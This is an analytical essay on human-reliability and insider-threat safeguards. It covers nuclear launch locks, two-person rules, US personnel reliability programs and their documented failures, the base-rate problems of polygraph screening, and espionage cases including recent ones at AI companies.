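The services adopted coded locks at different times. American weapons assigned to NATO received them first, from 1962. Land-based missiles and long-range bombers followed, but by most accounts they had no working codes until the 1970s. Submarine weapons still had no coded locks in 1987, when the Brookings study explained that a launch required so many people that an accidental one was very unlikely. In 1994 the Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* set a deadline of 1997 for coded controls on every nuclear weapon system, including submarines. The Defense Department's handbook now reports that missile,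 submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside.

The reason for the delay was that an attack might destroy the people or transmitters that send the code, and a crew that never receives the code cannot fire. Cortino and Murphy describe one remedy developed in 1961, a missile carrying a transmitter that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could not send their orders.

Commanders may also have weakened the locks to keep them from delaying a launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the early codes on its missiles to a row of zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair is right, the locks would not have stopped a rogue crew during those years.

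### The Russian three-person rule

From the 1990s until 2013, American and Russian specialists compared their methods under a US program that helped Russia secure its nuclear warheads. Moon, a former manager in the program, recalls these exchanges in *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*. The Americans explained their two-person rule, and the Russian directorate that guards the warheads described a three-person rule, in which a supervisor monitors two people during any work on a warhead.

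A supervisor whose only job is to watch may notice more than a partner who is busy with a tool. The two workers can also watch each other, so theft or sabotage would require all three people to take part or fail to notice. Rank weakens this advantage, because workers may obey a superior's wrong order, as the first officer did on EgyptAir Flight 990. If both workers will do whatever the supervisor tells them, someone who wants to misuse the weapon needs to compromise only the supervisor.

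The Russians also worried about collusion between groups. When the two countries were designing a building where warheads would pass between trains and trucks, the Americans could not understand why the Russians wanted bulletproof glass inside the operations center. The Russians explained that it would separate the railcar crews from the site's guards, even while the two groups exchanged custody papers. Both groups had the same clearances and access to warheads. The American system also restricted access, but did not separate groups within a site to this extent.

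Glass makes it harder for personnel to agree privately on a plan during a shift, but cannot prevent them from doing so elsewhere. Russian personnel generally spent most of their careers at one remote base and lived in close communities with their colleagues. Moon considers this closeness a safeguard, because neighbors would quickly notice a stranger or odd behavior. It could also make people reluctant to report a friend. Moon gives no figures on thefts or violations that would show which country's rule worked better.

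### How the practice has failed

American failures are better documented. None led to an unauthorized launch, but that is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event.

In January 2001 a Russian delegation visited the US Navy's submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to see how the Americans controlled access to a warhead storage site, and exposed a weakness in the identity checks. At the last checkpoint, a guard was supposed to compare each visitor with the picture on an identity card. Two of the Russians had swapped cards, but the guard, an American contractor, looked at the cards and the faces without really comparing them and let both visitors in. When the Russians revealed the trick, the Americans drew machine guns and stopped the demonstration.

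A much more serious failure began on 29 August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, when crews loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles that the Air Force was retiring. None should have had a nuclear warhead, but six did. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. Hours after it arrived, the people unloading it noticed the warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

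A Defense Science Board task force led by the retired general Larry Welch investigated the incident for the Pentagon and published its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* in 2008. Several crews had skipped required checks while moving the missiles from the storage building to the runway. Before takeoff, a member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the six without warheads. The task force concluded that the underlying problems had developed over more than a decade as the Air Force paid less attention to its nuclear work.

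This happened at Minot even though the crews worked in groups, because they all believed that the missiles were harmless. If each crew assumes that the one before has checked, the later checks add almost no protection. This is a common-mode failure, and it happened without an enemy. A compromised insider who understood the habit would have had to deceive only the first crew.

Launch centers have also had violations. One of the two officers may sleep during the long shifts, but Air Force safety rules require both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the center's heavy blast door is unsecured. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had punished launch officers for two cases that year, at different bases, in which a crew had left the door open while one officer slept. The officer who was awake therefore had neither an alert partner nor the protection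 of a closed door.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Agents investigating illegal drugs had found test answers on officers' phones. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Officials believed that about 40 had taken part directly and that many of the others had known about it and not reported it.

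An Air Force investigation led by Lieutenant General James Holmes blamed much of the cheating on how commanders used the tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. Most of those who cheated could probably have passed honestly. In March 2014 the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base from their posts.

The two-person rule depends on people reporting a colleague's wrong step, but dozens of officers whom the Air Force had screened and trained for this work kept quiet about the cheating to protect their friends or their careers. They might well have stopped a colleague from attempting an unauthorized launch, which is far more serious than sharing test answers. The cheating also made the tests weaker evidence that both members of a crew knew their procedures well enough to catch a mistake.

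## Selecting and watching the people who hold the keys

The launch officers who cheated at Malmstrom had all passed the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which the US military uses to choose people for nuclear duties and monitor them afterwards. The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a stricter equivalent called the Human Reliability Program (HRP). Both programs are meant to keep people out of dangerous work if illness, drinking, debts or dishonesty makes them a risk.

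### One candidate's path through the PRP

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sorts posts by what their holders could do. A critical post combines access to nuclear weapons with the technical knowledge to damage or misuse them, or gives control over the codes that release them. Launch officers, bomber pilots and members of Air Force teams that replace aging parts in the weapons hold critical posts. A controlled post, such as that of a crane operator or a guard inside the restricted area, gives access without that knowledge. People in both kinds of post must be certified, but a cook at the same base does not need certification.

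The sergeant first needs a security clearance, at Top Secret level for a critical post or Secret for a controlled one. Investigators must normally have completed the background check within the past five years. Medical staff then read the sergeant's health records and tell the certifying official, usually the unit's commander, about anything that might affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, a doctor evaluates the sergeant and adds a mental health consultation if one seems warranted. The manual doesn't require a psychological test for everyone.

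The certifying official also reads the sergeant's personnel file, checks that the sergeant can learn the job, and holds a personal interview separate from the usual briefing for newcomers. Drug testing is compulsory. The official looks for a dependable, alert and emotionally stable person with sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The manual lists worrying signs, such as debt, alongside circumstances that may excuse them, such as a medical emergency that caused the debt. The official is expected to weigh these using common sense rather than add up a score.

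A more senior reviewing official must screen and certify the certifying official. The reviewing official doesn't need certification unless other duties require it, so the chain of vetting ends with that official.

After certification, the certifying official must observe the sergeant frequently, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. The sergeant must let officials see medical, police, employment and credit records, and must report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's reliability. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires the sergeant to report relevant treatment off the base, including appointments by phone or video. Anyone who fails to report may also come under suspicion.

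If the police stop the sergeant for drunk driving, the certifying official must at least suspend the sergeant from nuclear duties, for up to three months at a time and no more than a year in total. If the official decides that the sergeant no longer meets the standard, the next step is decertification. The official has 15 working days to give the reasons in writing, and the reviewing official has another 15 to rule. An approved decertification goes on the sergeant's permanent record.

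The official must disqualify a person for some findings, including drug dealing, severe addiction and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The official's own "loss of confidence" in the person is on the same list, which gives one commander a great deal of power. According to ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, the Army and the Navy accept a written rebuttal of a disqualification, while the Air Force only lets the person ask a higher authority to reconsider.

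Decertification can be reversed if its cause no longer exists. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder must complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and then get a favorable prognosis. The head of the service or agency must approve the return, and the person must go through the initial screening again.

### What the Energy Department does differently

The Department of Energy regulation *Human Reliability Program* (2004, since amended several times) covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most closely guarded category of nuclear material, or know the weaknesses in the protection of shipments. Before adding a post to the program, a manager must consider whether a lock, a barrier or a change in procedure would make the screening unnecessary.

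| | PRP (military) | HRP (Energy Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Continuing observation, with a new background check every five years | New certification every year |
| Psychological checks | A consultation if something suggests a need | A test at entry and every third year, and a psychologist's interview every year |
| Past use of hallucinogens | Any use of a drug that could cause flashbacks disqualifies | Use within the past five years, or later flashbacks, disqualifies |
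| Challenging a removal | Depends on the service | A hearing before an administrative judge |

Each year, an employee's supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a security specialist review the employee. The employee also takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and must appear within two hours of being notified. Anyone who has been off sick for five days in a row must see one of the program's doctors or psychologists before resuming normal duties.

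A supervisor who reasonably believes that an employee is unreliable must take that person off sensitive work immediately. If the department later revokes the certification, the employee can bring a lawyer and call witnesses at the hearing but must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary. The judge must resolve any doubt against the employee.

Yearly checks should reveal a new illness or addiction sooner than checks every five years, and four reviewers are less likely than one commander to miss a problem. All four may still miss the same problem, because the manager relies on what the supervisor and the doctor report.

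The HRP regulation may now need periodic renewal. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, would make the rule expire after five years unless the department extended it. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless it drew significant objections. Most of the regulations it covers would expire after one year, but the department gave the HRP rule five because the program protects staff, facilities and nuclear material.

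### Reading the decertification figures

The fullest public figures on removals from the Personnel Reliability Program are in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991). Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, used the Pentagon's annual reports on the program.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified that year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
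| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automated security systems. Abrams gives a total of 66,503 removals over the sixteen years, but his yearly figures and his figures by cause both add up to 66,133. Drug abuse was the largest cause (30 percent), followed by mental, physical or character traits that made a person unreliable (20 percent), court-martial or other serious trouble with the law (16 percent), poor attitude (15 percent), alcohol abuse (11 percent) and negligence (8 percent).

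The removal rate stayed close to 5 percent until 1983 and fell to 3.6 percent in 1984. Abrams thinks the main reason for the fall was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. The delay is consistent with this, because testing would catch existing users before it deterred new ones. Abrams found no evidence for another possible explanation, that commanders had become less watchful.

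From the 1990 figures he infers that "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" remained in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because the 1,900 were the people whom the program had removed. The number still in their posts depends on how long an unfit person typically goes unnoticed:

number in post = number removed per year × average years before removal.

If it takes a year on average to catch an unfit person, 1,900 such people would be in post at any time. The number would be about 160 if it takes a month, and 5,700 if it takes three years. People who are never caught would add to each figure. Abrams gives no evidence about the delay, so his figure could be too high or too low.

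He also treats every removal as a sign of instability, but psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for about 27 percent of removals in 1990, or roughly 510 people. Some of those removed for other reasons, such as carelessness, may also have been dangerous, but they posed a different kind of risk. We can't tell from the figures how much harm the program prevented, because nobody knows how many of the people it removed would have misused a weapon.

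The services still have to report their certifications and decertifications to the Pentagon every year, but modern headcounts are hard to compare with Abrams's because the Air Force now puts its security forces under a separate reliability program.

### Too much paperwork

Abrams wanted the military to screen people more thoroughly, with standard psychological tests and a doctor's examination for every candidate. By contrast, a Pentagon advisory task force reported in April 2013 that the PRP was still "mired in bureaucratic excesses" that made it less effective, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*.

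Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered a review of the nuclear forces after the cheating scandal, allegations of drug use and reports of low morale (Carroll, 2014, *Hagel ordering full review of nuclear force*). An internal team and an independent team both found the nuclear deterrent safe and secure but short of resources and troubled by personnel problems, according to Hagel's memorandum on the results, *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (Department of Defense, 2014). A Department of Defense summary (2014) listed the PRP among the problem areas.

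The PRP manual that followed in January 2015 forbids the services to add requirements and makes the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, later found that the services had made the changes the reviewers recommended to reduce the administrative burden. The changes probably also made the program better, because a commander who spends less time checking forms has more time to get to know the crew. They also make the program more dependent on that commander's judgment.

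### The Bangor cases

Four cases connected with the Navy's submarine base at Bangor, Washington, tested how well the PRP detects trouble. About 5,000 servicemen worked at the base, and 1,024 of them were PRP-certified to handle its 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams reports that all four men in these cases had been certified.

- In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. His behavior had been strange for several weeks. He had spoken of suicide, stuck a needle and thread into his arms, and said that he was a soldier who had died in Vietnam and been reborn.
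- In July 1989 Tommy Metcalf, who helped operate the missile controls on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement.
- In August 1989 police arrested Commander William Pawlyk after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. He had earlier commanded a submarine group at Bangor, but by then he led a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon.
- In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who did the same job as Metcalf on the submarine *Michigan*, shot two crewmates dead. He then killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and finally killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this account and claimed that Drizpaul was himself a murder victim.

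None of the four misused a nuclear weapon. Jelly showed such plain signs of trouble that a report would have led to his decertification, but his colleagues did not make one. The Navy later learned that people had known Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. The admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific called this a "significant lapse in security".

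Peer reporting, which the PRP relies on because a commander can't watch everyone, failed in both cases. The signs in Drizpaul's case were less clear than they can seem, since a base with a thousand certified young men probably had others who drank too much and told wild stories, most of whom would never hurt anyone. But Jelly needed help once he talked of suicide, whether or not he was a danger to anyone else.

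The Navy found nothing wrong with Metcalf's screening. If that is right, some dangerous people show no signs that screening can detect. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) quotes two Navy researchers who similarly reported in 1963 that the sailors in the most dangerous situations had shown no psychiatric disturbance when they were first assigned. The work itself may cause some of the problems. Launch officers spent up to a year of a four-year tour underground, and submarine crews lived on an 18-hour day that disturbed their sleep.

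### Bruce Ivins and the laboratories

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

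No court tested that conclusion, and in 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case still shows a failure of vetting, because Ivins should not have had access to anthrax whether or not he was guilty. A panel of experts, most of them psychiatrists, read his medical records with a federal judge's permission. They reported in 2011 that he had broken into the houses of a college sorority he was obsessed with, and that in 2000 he had told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had signed forms that allowed the Army to see his records, but nobody followed up.

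Investigators also relied on records of Ivins working alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before the mailings. A two-person rule would have required a second person to be there.

The case led to a debate about whether every American laboratory with dangerous germs should have a program like the PRP. Supporters could point out that a single scientist might kill many people and that Ivins's history was the kind such a program looks for. Germs are also harder to track than warheads. A scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more from it, so an inventory may not reveal the theft.

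The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability program in 2009. It found too little evidence that such programs stop insiders to justify the burden on laboratories, and feared that they would drive scientists away from useful research. It preferred to strengthen existing screening and encourage scientists to watch out for one another.

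The board was right that the evidence is thin, and it will probably stay thin because attacks by scientists are so rare. If one scientist in a group of 10,000 is dangerous, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones will cast suspicion on about 500 innocent people, whether or not it finds the dangerous one. But Ivins's case required only that somebody read a file the Army already had permission to see.

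As a compromise, the government adopted federal rules in 2012 that require laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own procedure.

### Hiding illness to keep the job

The most serious objection to these programs is that they give people a reason to hide the problems the programs are meant to reveal. A technician who tells a doctor about depression may lose the work they trained for, at least for a time. The same fear exists in aviation. Andreas Lubitz hid his illness from Germanwings, which recorded him as fit. After the crash, German prosecutors found torn-up sick notes at his home, including one for the day of the flight.

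Suppose that 100 people in sensitive posts become depressed. If a strict program removes everyone who asks for help, perhaps only 10 will ask, and the other 90 will stay at work without treatment. If a more lenient program removes only those who are a danger, perhaps 60 will ask. Doctors might take 20 of them off duty and monitor the other 40, which leaves 40 people untreated instead of 90. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more lenient rule could be safer. It would be less safe if doctors often misjudged who was a danger.

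Commanders sometimes have reasons not to report or act on problems among their personnel. Abrams reports that some were reluctant to give a psychiatric disorder as the reason for a transfer because of the stigma, which also makes the official statistics less reliable. Others could not spare the staff. At one Army nuclear missile site, a company commander spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for drug detection, knowing that certified replacements were scarce. He acted only after the police arrested some of his soldiers. The pressure would be worse in a war, and by 1991 the Pentagon was calling the PRP a "peacetime program" whose procedures might be impractical in wartime.

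Some reforms try to make people less reluctant to ask for help. The Department of the Air Force now tells commanders that losing certification is not a punishment and that they must not remove people merely to avoid risk. A commander can end a suspension as soon as the problem is resolved or under control. Doctors can describe the effect of an illness in general terms to protect private details, and they can have a victim of sexual assault suspended without telling the commander about the assault. At the Energy Department, temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut an employee's pay.

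The Air Force has made a similar change for aircrew, outside the PRP. According to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, aircrew can now have up to 60 days of mental health treatment before they need a waiver to return to flying. Long waits under the old policy had hurt their chances of promotion.

These changes should help, but airmen who have heard that decertification isn't a punishment also know that it goes on their permanent record. It is hard to measure whether more people now come forward, because those who still hide an illness aren't counted.

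### Whether the programs would notice a persuaded person

Over several months, somebody could convince a healthy, sober, solvent and competent technician that her superiors are about to do something terrible and that she can prevent it by breaking one rule. She would not think of herself as disloyal.

Most of the PRP's suitability factors would not apply to her. They cover personal conduct, mental disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. ClearanceJobs points out that they omit allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities, which are all in the security clearance guidelines. The omission matters less because everyone in the PRP needs a clearance and the manual separately requires allegiance to the United States. But an investigator who checks for foreign ties will find nothing if the persuader is an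 American or uses a false name.

The Energy Department defines reliability as the ability to follow security and safety rules. The technician has followed them all, and will probably do so until she acts. The department's list of warning signs includes deceit, hostility, money trouble and marked changes in behavior. A supervisor might notice the last of these if her new belief makes her anxious or withdrawn. The list ends with "any unusual conduct" that suggests unreliability, which is too broad to tell a supervisor what to look for. Neither program lists an attempt by someone else to persuade the employee.

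Other parts of the programs might detect the change in the technician's views. A colleague may hear her repeat her new opinions, or a psychologist might draw them out in the yearly interview. Some posts also require polygraph examinations, though their accuracy is disputed. But she can keep quiet if the persuader advises her to, and background checks happen only every five years, so a change that takes a few months can occur between them.

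Screening therefore changes which insiders are left to worry about. Suppose an insider has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, half of it from weaknesses such as debt or addiction and half from persuasion. If screening removes four-fifths of the risk from weaknesses but none of the risk from persuasion, the total falls to 0.6 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but persuasion now accounts for five-sixths of the risk.

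Programs could also screen for beliefs, as the PRP already does to some extent. It requires a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, and commanders removed more than 10,000 people for poor attitude or lack of motivation between 1978 and 1989. Abrams's figures don't show how many of them had come to doubt the mission and how many were bored. But a commander who removes everyone with doubts may also remove the people most willing to refuse a wrong order or challenge a partner, and two-person control depends on them. Those who remain may also be more alike, so an argument that persuades one is more likely to persuade the next.

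## Detecting a compromised insider already at work

Researchers for the US Defense Department have studied more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offenses after the Second World War. Only one, Ana Montes, seems to have joined the government already intending to spy. A background check before hiring could not have caught the others, because there was nothing to find yet. An insider-threat program tries to detect such a change while the person is still employed, early enough to limit the harm.

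### From a signal to a decision

Suppose that a records officer at a defense ministry begins copying files late at night. An insider-threat program would have to take five steps to deal with her:

1. Collect signals. Software logs what she opens, prints and copies. Other records show her debts and foreign trips, and colleagues can report behavior that worries them.
2. Combine them. The computer department has the log, the travel office has the trips, and her supervisor has heard the colleague's remark. Each may mean little until somebody puts them in one file.
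3. Triage. Most odd behavior has an innocent cause, so a specialist decides which files to examine first.
4. Inquire. Investigators find out, preferably without alerting her, whether her work explains the copying.
5. Act. They may close the file, offer her help with her debts, remove her access or call the police.

An insider-threat program fails if any one of its five steps fails, whereas a two-person rule fails only if both people do. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole program works about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

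Computer logs are most useful against insiders who look for information they don't need. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, compared ten spies with seven insiders at nuclear and radiological sites. Seven of the ten spies got their information through their normal duties, so a search for unusual access would have found little. The other three tried to widen their access, which drew attention from colleagues and investigators. Camp and Williams chose the ten cases for the variety of their lessons, so the proportion may not hold for spies in general.

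### The American program

In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The year before, WikiLeaks had begun publishing hundreds of thousands of classified documents from Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst. The order, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, requires agencies with classified networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, run an insider-threat program, and report every year on their compliance. It also created a task force to help agencies do this. *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, a page from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, dates the first minimum standards to November 2012. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, these standards require agencies to be able to gather, integrate, centrally analyze and respond to information about threats.

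Continuous vetting now supplies many of the signals. The government runs ongoing automated checks for events such as an arrest or a serious debt, instead of investigating each employee only every few years. About four million people with security clearances were enrolled by December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). Some alerts come from Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an employer when police take an enrolled person's fingerprints. In February 2026, after a pilot, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks, began extending Rap Back to more contractors (DCSA, 2026).

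The agency retired the old periodic reinvestigation at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a government progress report. This closes a gap that some convicted spies say they used, because they expected nobody to look closely between checks. It also means that more frequent checks are replacing the five-year check in the rules for nuclear personnel.

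The change is incomplete. An earlier progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, schedules people in low-risk posts for fiscal year 2027. GAO (2025) blamed the slow pace on delays in a new computer system. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for people with security clearances, puts enrollment at 74 percent of the whole vetted workforce in early 2026, no higher than in the previous quarter.

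The same article reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, four million people would produce about 45,000 alerts a quarter. An alert about a debt doesn't mean that someone is accused of spying, so a person still has to decide which alerts matter. The checks also cover only what reaches a database, so a persuaded insider with no debts or arrests would probably not trigger an alert.

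### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Spies are rare, which creates a problem for any test meant to detect them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In its example, an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The agency must choose a threshold for how strong the signs of deception have to be before a person fails.

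| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8 in 1,606, or about 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 2 in 41, or about 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of other employees fail the test, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999 before the test. Failing multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 999, which is still only about one chance in 200.

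A stricter threshold spares almost all the innocent people and makes a failed test about ten times more informative, but eight of the ten spies now pass and go back to work. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better test or more evidence.

Spies may be much rarer than this. More than 20 million people have held American clearances since the Second World War, so the 200 or so convicted spies amount to about one in 100,000. At that rate, a million employees would include ten spies, and the sensitive threshold would catch eight of them while failing about 160,000 innocent people. The true rate is higher because some spies are never caught, but nobody knows how much higher.

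In its example, the council also assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than the research supports. The 57 studies it found good enough to use were all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about one known event. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses that the machine measures. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter some people and lead others to confess, but only if they believe it works.

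Doctors handle a similar problem by giving a more accurate test to those who test positive on the first one. An agency could follow up the 1,606 failures with an inquiry that identifies 80 percent of the spies among them and wrongly implicates 5 percent of the innocent. That would leave about 6 spies and 80 innocent people. This calculation assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent. If anxiety makes some honest employees fail the polygraph and then make a bad impression in an interview, the second step will clear fewer of them. The council thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine methods, but it found no serious studies of how well this worked and no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph.

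The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces roughly a tenth as many false alarms. The reduction makes sense if the posts still subject to testing are the ones where a spy could do the most damage.

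### Cases in which a step failed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and several of the agents he betrayed were executed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His finances were a better signal, since he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a government salary. In 1989 a colleague reported his spending, but the inquiry moved slowly, and CIA investigators were too ready to believe that the money came from his wife's family. Passing the 1991 polygraph probably also helped him avoid detection. The National Research Council warns that too much faith in the polygraph can lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

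The warning signs about Jack Teixeira never reached the people who should have combined them. Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends there, and no outsider was directing him. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. They told him to stop but did not properly report it to security officials. Some members of the unit feared that those officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have ended the leaks months earlier.

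Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, gave far more open warnings. In November 2009 he shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years beforehand he had defended suicide bombing and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. According to Bunn and Sagan, the procedure for removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. The Army kept detailed files on an officer only at his current post and destroyed them when he moved on. The evaluations that followed Hasan from post to post were all positive, although he did his job very badly.

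An FBI-led task force in San Diego had meanwhile obtained emails between Hasan and a foreign extremist, reportedly the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. A second task force in Washington checked Hasan's Army record, found the praise, and decided the emails were probably part of his research. The supervisors who had avoided an awkward evaluation had therefore also misled the investigators. A military court sentenced Hasan to death in 2013, and the Army executed him on 5 December 2026 (Pantazi, 2026, *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad*).

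Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He belonged to the organization that was looking for him, and the Justice Department's inspector general described in 2003 how he searched its case files for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages, to learn whether anyone suspected him. The computer system recorded these searches, but the FBI did not routinely review the record. Checking it for such searches would have raised unusually few false alarms, because many honest employees have debts or work late, but very few would look for their own home address in files about spies.

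While Hanssen was checking the files, investigators were pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. Kelley passed a polygraph, as Ames had, but this time the investigators did not believe the result. The FBI identified Hanssen only after it bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Acting too early can also ruin a case. Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer, spied for the Soviet Union from 1980. Investigators discounted a report from his former wife in 1982. In 1986 they interviewed him without first gathering evidence, hoping he would confess. He realized they suspected him and fled to the Soviet Union. Camp and Williams add that no colleague had reported him in nearly ten years, despite his odd hours, foreign travel and unexplained money.

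The seven cases at nuclear sites also lacked a strong habit of reporting. At a Russian isotope plant, workers excused colleagues who were stealing, saying there was no other way to make money. These workers already knew about the thefts, so more training in how to spot a thief would not have made them report one.

### Why a 97 percent figure misleads

In a 2008 study of computer sabotage, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of Carnegie Mellon University reported that 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or colleagues with their behavior. Managers might conclude that they can prevent sabotage by investigating everyone who worries a colleague.

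But the study looked back only at known saboteurs and did not count the people who worried their colleagues and never sabotaged anything. Its 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show how likely an employee who worries colleagues is to be a saboteur. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, including 10 future saboteurs, all of whom worry somebody. If 1 percent of the harmless employees also worry somebody, the company has about 110 people to look into, and one in eleven is a saboteur. If 20 percent of them do, it has about 2,000 people to look into, and only one in 200 is a saboteur.

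The second company may be more realistic, because the worrying behavior included common things like arguments and poor work. Hindsight probably inflates the figure too, since people questioned after an attack will search their memories for anything strange. The study is still a good reason to take colleagues' worries seriously. A quiet conversation with each of 2,000 people could be worthwhile, especially if some of them need help, but suspending them all would be absurd.

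### Cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2024, it said he had moved confidential files about AI to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into new documents and uploaded those. This helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so the entry log showed him at work in California.

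Google examined the network activity of one of its engineers only after learning that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then found uploads going back more than a year. The company already had records of the uploads, but nobody had picked them out from other engineers' activity.

In a more recent case, still before the courts, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that its executives used. He has not been convicted. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said that it used its AI models to work out what the device was and who had planted it, and that it had no sign that the employee had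 wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes a Justice Department press release, the recorder had been in place for about two days. Before that, prosecutors say, Alfozan had repeatedly used a company productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Employees ask about meeting rooms every day, so these questions seem suspicious only in hindsight. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. An employer's logs would not normally cover a relative's private account.

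OpenAI kept watching the room after it found the device. A hidden camera allegedly recorded Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October, and the FBI arrested him four days later. If the allegations are true, waiting produced much better evidence than an immediate interview would have, as Souther's escape suggests.

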